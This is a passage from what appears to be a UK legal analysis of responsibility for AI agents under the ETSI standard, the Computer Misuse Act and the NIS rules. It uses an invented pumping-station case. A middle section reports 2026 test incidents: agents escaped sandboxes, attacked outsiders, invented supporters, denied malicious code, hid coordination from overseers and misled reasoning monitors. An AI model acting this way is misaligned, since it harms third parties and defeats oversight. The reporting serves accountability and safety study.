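Developers likewise have to keep an audit trail, but sharing the design documents is only recommended, and sharing the log of prompt changes is optional. After the shutdown, the water company would want to know whether someone had altered the agent's instructions the week before, but under the standard the integrator could refuse to tell it. Developers must, however, tell System Operators about security threats they cannot resolve, and an outside Developer must provide whatever a System Operator needs to write guidance for End-users.

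Four of the five provisions on human responsibility are recommendations. The fifth requires organisations that rely on human oversight to control a risk to back it with technical measures. This gives some protection to the night engineer who has to watch 300 schedule changes, because the water company could not treat assigning someone to the shift as a sufficient control. ETSI's guide is better still on this point, because it advises against designs that condition people to click an approve button and suggests regularly testing whether reviewers make the right decisions.

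The guide also helps with choosing between approval and intervention. In one example, a chatbot can book appointments and order office supplies. These actions have a low to moderate impact, so it is enough that a person can cancel them afterwards. The chatbot can also offer personalised packages to customers, but a person has to approve each one because the legal and reputational risks are high. This matches the cyber agencies' advice to keep human approval for high-impact actions, which would include closing a pumping station.

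The duty to repeat the threat analysis when a setting changes could prevent a common mistake. An organisation may assess an agent carefully at installation, then six months later take a few minutes to give it a new goal or access to another system without reassessing the security risks. Under the standard, either change should trigger a new analysis.

The disposal provisions fit agents less well. ETSI wrote them with data and models in mind, and they do not mention the accounts and credentials an agent may hold in other systems. An organisation could delete an agent without disabling the password it used to access pump controls, for example.

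### When an integrator is a Developer, a System Operator or both

An integrator's role depends on what it does, whatever the contract calls it.

| What the integrator does | Likely role |
|---|---|
| Sells an agent without developing or deploying it | None |
| Installs another company's agent unchanged | System Operator |
| Maintains an agent that somebody else installed | System Operator |
| Adapts an agent and hands it over for the customer to install | Developer |
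| Designs or adapts an agent, then installs or maintains it | Developer and System Operator |

The first row follows the Code's list of common cases, where the UK government explains that companies that only sell AI models or components are unlikely to be in scope. ETSI left this list out of the standard, but the standard's definitions lead to the same result.

The hardest term to apply is "adapting", which neither document defines. Retraining the model clearly counts. Building a new tool that lets the agent control pumps very probably counts too, because it changes the system even though the model stays the same. Typing the customer's name into a settings page surely does not. Many integration jobs fall between these examples, and an integrator that rewrites an agent's standing instructions would be wise to assume that it has become a Developer.

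In the invented case, the vendor is a Developer because it trained the model. The integrator is a Developer because it designed the agent, and a System Operator because it connected the agent to the pump and customer systems. It therefore had to test the agent before release and again before deployment, keep the audit trail and limit the permissions. The integrator remains a System Operator after the installation if it has a maintenance contract, but the standard does not make clear when its role ended if it left.

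The water company is a System Operator as well, because it is responsible for deploying the agent in its own infrastructure, even though it hired a contractor. It is also a Data Custodian, because it controls access to its customer records. It is probably not a Developer. It chose the goal of efficiency, but every customer has to give an agent some goal, and counting that as "adapting" would make almost every System Operator a Developer.

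Some of a System Operator's duties are very hard for the water company to hand over. System Operators have to choose controls that fit their own risk tolerance, and an integrator cannot decide how much risk of a town losing its water supply the company should accept. The company also has to carry out due diligence on the integrator, which the integrator cannot do for it. It has to explain the agent's limitations to the engineers who work with the agent, and it needs a recovery plan that its own staff can carry out at night.

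The standard also imposes a duty to assess what problem an AI system is meant to solve before deciding to create it. ETSI's guide suggests considering whether a simpler algorithm would do the job, and one may well have been enough for pump scheduling.

The remaining duties overlap. Both companies had to make sure the agent had only the permissions it needed, and both apparently failed, because an agent doesn't need the power to close a whole station on its own in order to schedule maintenance. Neither company can use the other's failure as an excuse, since each owed the duty itself under the standard. The standard establishes who had to take precautions, but not what share of the £4 million each company should pay.

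### When the vendor hosts and runs the agent

Suppose instead that there is no integrator. The vendor designs the agent, runs it on its own servers and sells access to it as a service. The agent sends instructions to the pumps through a connection the water company has opened.

The vendor is now both Developer and System Operator, because it deploys and maintains the system under contract. The water company is probably a System Operator too. The government's list of common cases treats an organisation that only uses third-party AI components as a likely System Operator, and the company has given the agent control of its pumps. The company might argue that it has embedded nothing in its own infrastructure and that its staff are only End-users, but this argument is weak.

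So the water company's role stays the same, but it can do less on its own. It can log the commands that reach its pumps, but the vendor holds the record of why the agent sent them. It can test the agent before connecting it, but the vendor can change the model afterwards. ETSI recommends that Developers let customers preview changes and use versions of a model that stay fixed. A customer whose vendor offers neither may find that it is running a different agent from the one it tested.

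As a Developer, the vendor has to notify System Operators only about security updates. Its second role, as a System Operator, helps a little here because it also has to tell End-users, including the water company's engineers, before it updates a model for any reason.

The water company is still responsible for its side of the connection. It has to decide which commands the agent may send, check the vendor before signing and prepare to run the pumps without the service. Limiting the agent's permissions matters even more than before, because it is one of the few controls the company can enforce without the vendor's help.

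### Limits of the standard

The standard covers cyber security, and the pumping station had no security breach. If an attacker had hidden an instruction to close the station in a maintenance request, Developers and System Operators would have had a clear duty to design the system to withstand it. The standard applies much less clearly to the invented case, in which the agent pursued its goal too literally. The requirement on permissions still applies, as does a duty to design systems that withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure", but it is debatable whether an agent that does what its goal and permissions allow has failed in that sense. The companies could therefore be in very different positions under the standard after identical losses, depending on whether an attacker was involved.

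ETSI also wrote the standard for AI systems in general. It defines an AI system by its outputs, such as forecasts, recommendations and decisions, and does not define an agent. The guide does define agentic systems and "excessive agency", where a system can act beyond its intended scope. But none of its main worked examples involves control of physical machinery. They cover chatbots, a fraud detection model, a company that sells access to a large language model, and small organisations that use open models. ETSI therefore gives infrastructure companies little help in applying its advice, such as that on cancelling a stationery order, to systems like the water supply.

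ETSI acknowledges in the standard that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls. It also warns in the guide that organisations still have to meet their other regulatory obligations.

The standard is voluntary, so organisations have to follow it only if someone else requires them to. In a DSIT blog post, *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall suggests that organisations cite it in their supplier requirements and procurement. A large buyer such as a water company could make compliance a condition of purchase, and the contract could then turn a "should" in the standard into an obligation. The standard is also the main source for NCSC-IE's *Secure AI Adoption* (2026), which is guidance for Ireland's public sector and has no effect in the UK.

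### Conformity checks and revisions in 2026

In its guide, ETSI tells organisations to ask their providers for evidence of compliance but doesn't explain how to verify that a system meets each provision. A companion specification, TS 104 216, is meant to explain this, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). Without an agreed method of assessment, "compliant with EN 304 223" may mean little more than that a supplier has read the standard and judged its own system compliant.

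Later that month ETSI (2026) launched another specification, TS 104 008, for the continuous assessment of AI systems that change through updates and retraining. Continuous assessment suits agents because their behaviour can change after a one-off inspection. However, the specification describes a general method closely linked to the EU AI Act, and an assessment under it does not certify compliance with EN 304 223.

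techUK, a trade body for technology companies, also reported that the government would soon update its Code to match the European standard. By 19 May the web page for the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still showed no revision. The difference matters mainly to contractors that do only maintenance, and a buyer can avoid the problem by citing the European standard instead of the Code.

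There is no sign of a version of the standard written for agents. In July 2026, ETSI's *TC SAI*, the web page of its AI security committee, listed four documents on computing platforms, incident reporting and harm from generative AI. On 20 October ETSI (2026) hosted a conference talk by the consultant Scott Cadzow on the existing standard as a baseline for agentic AI. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has a project on agents called *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents*. It plans to consult ETSI's committee, among other groups, and expects to finish in the last quarter of 2028.

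## AI agents that acted against outsiders in July 2026

The NCSC's advice and the ETSI standard mostly help an organisation protect itself, but an agent can also harm people who have no connection with its operator. In July and August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and two US developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each disclosed that agents in security tests had acted against outside people or companies, though nobody at the three organisations had ordered it. Their unusually detailed accounts show which choices the operator made and which the developer made. The incidents also expose a weakness in UK criminal law, because there may be nobody to punish when an agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative.

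### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI is a government body within DSIT (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It tests advanced models before and after release to find out what they could do in the wrong hands. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to reach a target, such as a protected piece of data.

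The team ran the challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

One Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. It chose a public software project unrelated to the test, proposed a change containing malicious code, and invented people to vouch for the change. It also wrote to the project's maintainers and left instructions for other AI tools to find. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts. Some later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind.

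A human maintainer refused the change. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces in part, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

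General security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. The agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, so for up to three days only the people they were targeting were in a position to stop them. AISI later contacted those affected and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left there.

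### What the operator chose and what the developers built

AISI was the operator, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the developers. AISI names several of its own decisions as contributing causes, but not all the causes are attributable to the same party.

AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a human attacker could do. The agents therefore had no barrier to escape. Willison, a software developer, found this the most surprising part of the report and the attacks that followed "entirely unsurprising". The operator is responsible for this decision, because a developer does not control its customer's network. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other tests, which makes its failure to use them here harder to defend. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

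AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block attempts to use a model for attacks. The developers share responsibility here, because AISI could do this only as a testing partner they trusted. A developer that lets a customer remove a safeguard knows that safety now depends more on the customer's own controls, and it can insist on seeing those controls first. Anthropic (2026) has since set requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without these safeguards.

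The test ran without live monitoring. Monitoring was the operator's job, though a developer's model can make it harder. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught it. They would have missed it, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A business whose vendor offers this kind of monitoring would be wise to monitor the agent's actions as well.

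In some runs AISI had misconfigured the task, and the agent wrongly concluded that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. Businesses can easily make the same mistake by setting a target that an agent's permissions do not allow it to meet. But AISI points out that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so the misconfiguration explains only some of the misbehaviour.

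AISI also had not told the agents what they must not do online, an omission that the law firm Pinsent Masons points out too. AISI says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave acceptably without a rule for every case. AISI, as the operator, was therefore relying on the developer's work.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested how far that reliance was reasonable. They replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the summary that the agent carried forward from its earlier work. They inserted as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

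This result counts against both parties. AISI could probably have prevented most of the harm with a plain prohibition, but it did not give one. However, the model sometimes attacks a stranger even after reading an instruction not to, and no operator should have to plan around that defect alone. The experiment may slightly overstate the defect, since an operator would normally put a prohibition in the agent's original instructions, where the model might give it more weight.

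AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Any business that accepts a vendor's upgrade without a fresh assessment makes the same mistake. The operator has to reassess the risk, but it depends on the developer to warn it of what has changed. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe.

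Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The operator's choices were the same for every model, so the differences must come largely from the models.

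The low figures may be misleading, because Anthropic's newer models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated.

The researchers think Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whichever conclusion let it carry on with the task. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. AISI has been sharing the records with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for outside review. METR does not appear to have published its findings on this incident.

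### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

OpenAI was both developer and operator in the intrusion into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards turned off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Unlike AISI, OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

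The agents got out through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they entered its systems using exposed credentials and further flaws. They obtained limited internal data and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, agents began using the software service to leave one another messages, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the security test. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed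 its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The 27 June decision is probably the most damaging fact about any operator in these incidents, because staff had the information and the power to act. Having a means of "pulling the plug", as the NCSC advised in August, would not have been enough, because OpenAI had one and did not use it.

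Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company then used AI agents to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it. OpenAI discovered its own role on 20 July, while investigating suspicious activity on its systems, and disclosed it the next day.

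HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the victim, first tried to analyse the malicious code with leading commercial AI models, but their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face had to use a freely downloadable model on its own machines instead. OpenAI had switched off the equivalent filters for the attacking agents.

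Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research reviewed this incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, looking mainly at the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. They described a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had approved. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

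METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, where the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also appeared, objected that a company with the power to redact a report has editorial control over it. This is a fair criticism of the arrangement, but it casts less doubt on the basic facts, because Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation.

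### The incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic searched the records of its tests and found four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outsiders' systems. Anthropic was both the developer and the operator in each. The outside company that built the tests acted much like an integrator, because it prepared the agents' environment. The agents were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

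In one incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded the company's users' data in bulk and deleted records. The security firm Irregular accepts in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a made-up company name in one of its tests matched a real internet domain because of a human oversight. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

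| Incident | Developer | Operator | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber test | Anthropic (17 actions); OpenAI (2 actions) | AISI | Maintainers of a software project, other GitHub users |
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, users of it and of other online services |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic, using a partner's tests | A company with a similar name, a security company, other third parties |

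On 30 July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, which placed most of the blame on how people had set up the tests. After further experiments, it later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what a model wrote about its own beliefs. Where the developer and operator are separate companies, a revision like this could shift much of the blame from one to the other, so settling with a vendor based on a first explanation would be risky for a business.

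Anthropic has given METR access to staff and records to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

### Why there may be no offender

Breaking into a computer is a crime throughout the UK under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. For the basic offence, in section 1, a prosecutor has to prove four things about the same person:

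- the person caused a computer to perform a function
- the person did so intending to secure access to a program or data on any computer, or to enable such access
- the access the person intended was unauthorised
- the person knew at the time that it was unauthorised.

An agent cannot commit this offence because it is not a legal person, so the question is whether the AISI researcher who started the run did. The researcher caused a computer to do something, which satisfies the first element, and wanted the agent to break into a network, which satisfies the second. The researcher had never heard of the software project, but the Act does not require the intent to be directed at any particular computer. However, the third and fourth elements are missing, because the network the researcher had in mind was AISI's own simulation, which AISI had authorised the agent to attack.

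The records of the run may contain passages that look very much like intent, including plans to deceive a real person. The law cannot combine an agent's apparent intent with a human's legal personality to make one complete offender. Charging the organisation might not help either, because prosecutors normally have to show that someone sufficiently senior had the guilty knowledge. Prosecuting AISI would face a further obstacle because it is part of a government department and the Crown is generally immune from prosecution.

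Section 3, which covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, seems more likely to apply. Recklessness about causing the impairment is enough, and "doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, which could cover a person who acts through an agent. HSF Kramer nevertheless doubts that section 3 closes the gap in the law. A person can be reckless about the harm but must still know that the act is unauthorised, and someone who has no idea that the agent is attacking an outsider doesn't know that. Section 3ZA, the Act's most serious offence, covers impairment that causes or risks serious damage, which could include damage to infrastructure, but it also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

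The water company's shutdown would not be an offence under any of these sections, because the company had authorised its agent to control the pumps. The agent might instead have found an old password in an email and used it to look up prices in an electricity supplier's private system. If no employee intended this or knew about it, there would probably be no offender. An engineer who told the agent to get the prices by any means, knowing that the supplier would object, could well be guilty. It is harder to say whether an engineer who noticed the intrusion halfway through and let it continue would be guilty. That engineer would know about the intrusion, but a court would have to decide whether failing to stop an agent counts as causing what it does next.

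Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, argues in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the next organisation in OpenAI's position may struggle to say it could not have foreseen the consequences. This is right, but foreseeability matters more to a negligence claim than to a charge under section 1. English courts sometimes let a jury infer intent if the defendant knew the result was virtually certain. A 60% rate of attack in simulations is alarming but well short of virtual certainty.

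Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, but quoted its chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". In the UK, a lack of malice would not in itself be a defence. A well-meaning researcher who knowingly enters a system without permission still commits an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. OpenAI's staff would be protected because none of them intended the access. The intrusion took place in the United States, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same question about the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

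The lawyers broadly agree that the Act still applies to attacks carried out through software, and that the mental element is the difficulty. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* suggests that attention may turn to how the organisation behind the system acted. HSF Kramer calls the position untested, so a court could read the Act more broadly than the firms expect.

Mishcon de Reya asks whether there should be an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of causing real-world cyber harm, but does not draft one. The criminal law already punishes carelessness in other dangerous activities, such as driving, which is an argument for the offence. However, the offence might discourage the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. "Release" would also need a careful definition, because AISI and OpenAI were running their agents privately and had not released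 them to anybody.

The choice between negligence and recklessness would matter. AISI did not anticipate that its agents would target real people, so a prosecutor might find negligence easier to show than recklessness. OpenAI's staff saw agents misuse internal systems and let the test continue, which is closer to recklessness, though their warnings mostly concerned OpenAI's own network.

Under current law, a UK victim that lost personal data in such an attack would normally have to tell the regulator within 72 hours and justify its own security, while the agent's operator might have committed no crime. In July, HSF Kramer expected the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to expand similar reporting duties. The victim could still seek compensation. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* explains that people and organisations are liable for what an AI system does, and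 that a civil claim does not generally depend on criminal intent.

### From security tests to ordinary business

The three organisations had asked their agents to attack something, and had removed safeguards that commercial customers normally get. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The US law firm Lowenstein Sandler reads AISI's report as a sign of where agents may be heading, not as evidence about ordinary deployment. It would be wrong to apply the 60% figure to an agent that schedules maintenance or processes invoices, because Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cyber security challenges and make no claim about other work.

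Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also tested its commercial safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the filters that check an agent's actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible, and the company was candid about the monitor that failed.

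Other features of the tests are common in business. Many companies give agents open internet access, do not watch them live and accept new models without repeating the risk assessment. Businesses also increasingly want agents for long and difficult tasks. Models can be confused about what is real outside tests too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal working traffic. At that rate, an organisation with thousands of agent sessions a week would see this regularly. An agent that mistakes a live pump for a simulated one has less reason to be careful.

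An agent can also cause problems for outsiders without breaking into anything. According to a New York Times report that Willison (2026) quoted in October, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them. For most businesses, an agent mistakenly submitting bogus orders, applications or complaints is probably a more realistic worry than an attack on a software project.

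Most businesses are also more likely to be targeted by such an agent than to operate one. AISI advises them to check outside code carefully, make cyber security a board responsibility and require Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security, throughout their supply chains. AISI's own changes are a better model for operators than its original set-up. It is restricting network access, adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that each task has a permitted solution. On 1 October AISI (2026) published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

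## Essential services: cyber security law and the clause on AI agents

The criminal law on hacking requires a person with a guilty mind, and when an AI agent does the hacking, there may be no such person. The UK's cyber security law for essential services instead places duties in advance on the companies that run those services, so after an incident a regulator always has somebody to question, whatever anyone intended.

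A Bill before Parliament would extend similar duties to some of those companies' suppliers. It gained a clause on AI agents in autumn 2026 but had not become law by the start of December.

### Operators of essential services

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS Regulations) apply across the UK. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, they cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. A company becomes an operator of an essential service if it meets the threshold for its sector, which for drinking water is supplying at least 200,000 people. A regulator can also designate a smaller company if an incident there would seriously disrupt the service.

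The list includes drinking water but not wastewater. An agent that closed a sewage pumping station would therefore probably fall outside the Regulations, even if the same company used the same software to run its drinking water pumps.

An operator has two main duties. It must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems its service relies on, and to limit the effects of an incident so that the service continues. It must also report any incident that significantly affects the continuity of the service, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Whether the effect is significant depends on how many people lose the service, for how long and over how wide an area.

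Twelve regulators enforce the Regulations, and the responsible body depends on the sector and the part of the UK.

| Service | England | Wales | Scotland | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero; Ofgem | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero; Ofgem | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero; Ofgem | Department of Finance |
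| Drinking water | Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs; Drinking Water Inspectorate | Welsh Ministers; Drinking Water Inspectorate | Drinking Water Quality Regulator | Department of Finance |
| Healthcare | Department of Health and Social Care | Welsh Ministers | Scottish Ministers | Department of Finance |

A regulator can demand information, inspect an operator, order it to fix a weakness and fine it. The maximum fine is £17 million for a material breach that created, or could have created, a significant risk to the service, and £1 million for a breach that is not material.

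Operators may feel less pressure than these figures suggest. When Ofgem's director for cyber regulation and AI gave evidence on the Bill, an MP raised industry concerns about low levels of incident reporting and enforcement under the existing rules, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)*.

### When an agent does the operator's work

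The NIS Regulations do not mention AI, but their security duty covers every network and information system that the essential service relies on, whoever built it. For a drinking water company, the UK government gives pump control systems and customer billing platforms as examples. The invented water company's agent could change both pump schedules and customer records, so the company's duty very probably covered everything the agent could reach.

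The same applies when a company outsources its technology. Regulators commonly assess operators against the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, under which an organisation that relies on a contractor or a cloud service remains accountable for protecting its essential function. An agent from an outside supplier is a dependency of the same kind. The operator may have a claim against the supplier, but it remains accountable to the regulator.

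The Regulations also apply whether or not there was an attacker. The government calls this an "all-hazards" approach, and its examples of hazards include equipment failure and human error. The Regulations therefore fit the pumping station case, which had no attacker, better than the AI cyber security standard, ETSI EN 304 223.

The water company could still argue, though weakly, that its systems were never compromised, since the agent used a permission the company had given it. If an operator has to manage the risk that a tired engineer will send the wrong command, it would be strange to excuse the operator when software sends the same command.

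An operator is not automatically at fault when a pumping station fails, because this can happen even if the operator has taken appropriate and proportionate measures. A regulator would look at what the operator did beforehand, such as whether it limited the agent's permissions, considered what the agent might do to improve efficiency, and kept a way to run the station by hand.

The NCSC's advice on agents is voluntary, but it would be useful evidence of what was appropriate. Operators must have regard to their own regulator's guidance, so a regulator could give the NCSC's advice more weight by adopting it.

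### Safety and physical machinery

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical plant, such as pumps, valves and turbines. In December 2025 cyber security agencies from several countries, including the NCSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies tell infrastructure companies to decide whether AI suits the task, to involve a person in important decisions, and to design the plant to keep running safely if the AI fails. They also say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

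Safety decisions can be difficult to recognise. Closing a pumping station is one, because it can lower the pressure in the pipes, which may let contaminants in, and can leave firefighters short of water. Rearranging a maintenance visit is not. An agent bought to manage a company's calendar could make a safety decision without anyone at the company realising it.

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) sets out good practice on governance, risk and staff competence. It adds no obligations and leaves existing ones with the companies that hold them. An electricity network company that uses an AI agent therefore has the same licence conditions and the same duties under the NIS Regulations as one that does not.

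Health and safety law in Great Britain leads to a similar result. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to run their undertakings so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not put the public at risk. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords held that this duty can extend to work an employer gives to an independent contractor, if the work is part of the employer's own undertaking. That case concerned a contractor's worker cleaning a tank at a chemical plant and did not involve software. But supplying water is plainly part of a water company's undertaking, so if the company could not escape the duty by hiring a contractor, it would also struggle to do so by using an AI agent.

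### What the Bill would change

The government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025) in November 2025. The bill's original text would amend the 2018 Regulations rather than replace them. The Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee began examining it on 1 September, according to UK Parliament.

MPs debated the Bill again in late November, after the Lords had added the clause on AI agents, according to Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported on 30 November that the government had not yet passed the Bill but planned to. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming" on 1 December.

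Responsibility for the Bill has also moved from DSIT, which introduced it and no longer exists, to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The October statement on strengthening the Bill came from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, through the Cabinet Office. A company that wants to influence the rules on agents may therefore have to talk to two departments as well as its own regulator.

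The Bill would bring four groups of companies within the regime:

- data centres above a size threshold
- medium and large managed service providers, which look after other organisations' IT
- large load controllers, which manage the electricity use of appliances such as car chargers
- suppliers that a regulator designates as critical.

The Bill would also change what companies have to report. At present they have to report an incident only if it has already disrupted the service significantly. The UK government gives an example of what this rule misses, in which criminals break into a hospital's systems and wait before locking the hospital out. Companies would have to report harmful breaches that could have a significant impact, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The NCSC would receive the report at the same time as the regulator. Data centres, digital service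 providers and managed service providers would also have to warn customers who were likely to have been affected.

The Bill as introduced would raise maximum fines for large companies. The limit for the more serious breaches would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and for lesser breaches £10 million or 2%, whichever is higher. For the more serious breaches, the 4% limit applies once turnover passes £425 million, so a water company with a turnover of £1 billion could be fined up to £40 million.

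Most of this would start only after the Bill becomes law and ministers use their powers under the Act to make secondary legislation. That applies to the new reporting duties and to the rules for data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers. The government also plans to use secondary legislation to set out how operators must manage risks from their suppliers. The UK government's *Futureproofing* (2025) suggests contractual requirements, security checks and continuity plans. An operator that had bought an agent without checking the integrator would then find it harder to argue that its measures were appropriate.

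### When a vendor or integrator would come within the Bill

The Bill would cover companies that build or sell AI agents only if they fit one of its categories. Which category they fit would depend mostly on what they do after the sale.

| What the supplier does | Likely position under the Bill |
|---|---|
| Installs an agent and leaves | Outside, unless a regulator designates it as a critical supplier |
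| Maintains the agent under contract, with access to the customer's systems | Managed service provider, if medium or large |
| Does the same work but is a small company | Outside, unless designated |
| Sells an agent directly to an essential service and hosts it | Possible critical supplier; perhaps also a digital or managed service provider |
| Licenses a model to an integrator, which supplies the essential service | Probably outside, because it does not supply the service directly |
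| Runs a large UK data centre | Within scope for the security of the data centre |

An integrator is most likely to come under the Bill as a managed service provider. In the Bill as introduced, a managed service is broadly the continuing management of a customer's IT, under a contract, by a supplier with access to the customer's systems. An integrator that monitors an agent, updates it and fixes its faults would usually fit that description, but one whose work ends at handover would not.

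Managed service providers would have a limited duty. Narayan told MPs in February 2026, according to Westminster Brief, that they would have to manage risks to the systems they rely on to provide their services. That duty would cover an agent running on the integrator's own servers. If the agent runs on the water company's machines, the integrator could argue that the duty covers only the connection it uses to reach them. The Information Commission would regulate the integrator and the Drinking Water Inspectorate would regulate the water company, so both could end up examining the same agent.

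Small integrators fall outside this category, although a ten-person firm can have administrator access to a whole region's pumps. Narayan acknowledged that size is an imperfect measure of risk and said that regulators could bring smaller providers into scope as critical suppliers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026).

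Critical supplier status is for suppliers whose failure could disrupt an essential service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. It resembles an existing scheme in finance. The government's main example is a pathology supplier to the NHS. A cyber attack on it in 2024 caused more than 11,000 appointments and procedures to be postponed and contributed to a patient's death. A vendor whose agent runs pumps for half the water companies in England might well qualify, but a firm with a single small customer probably would not.

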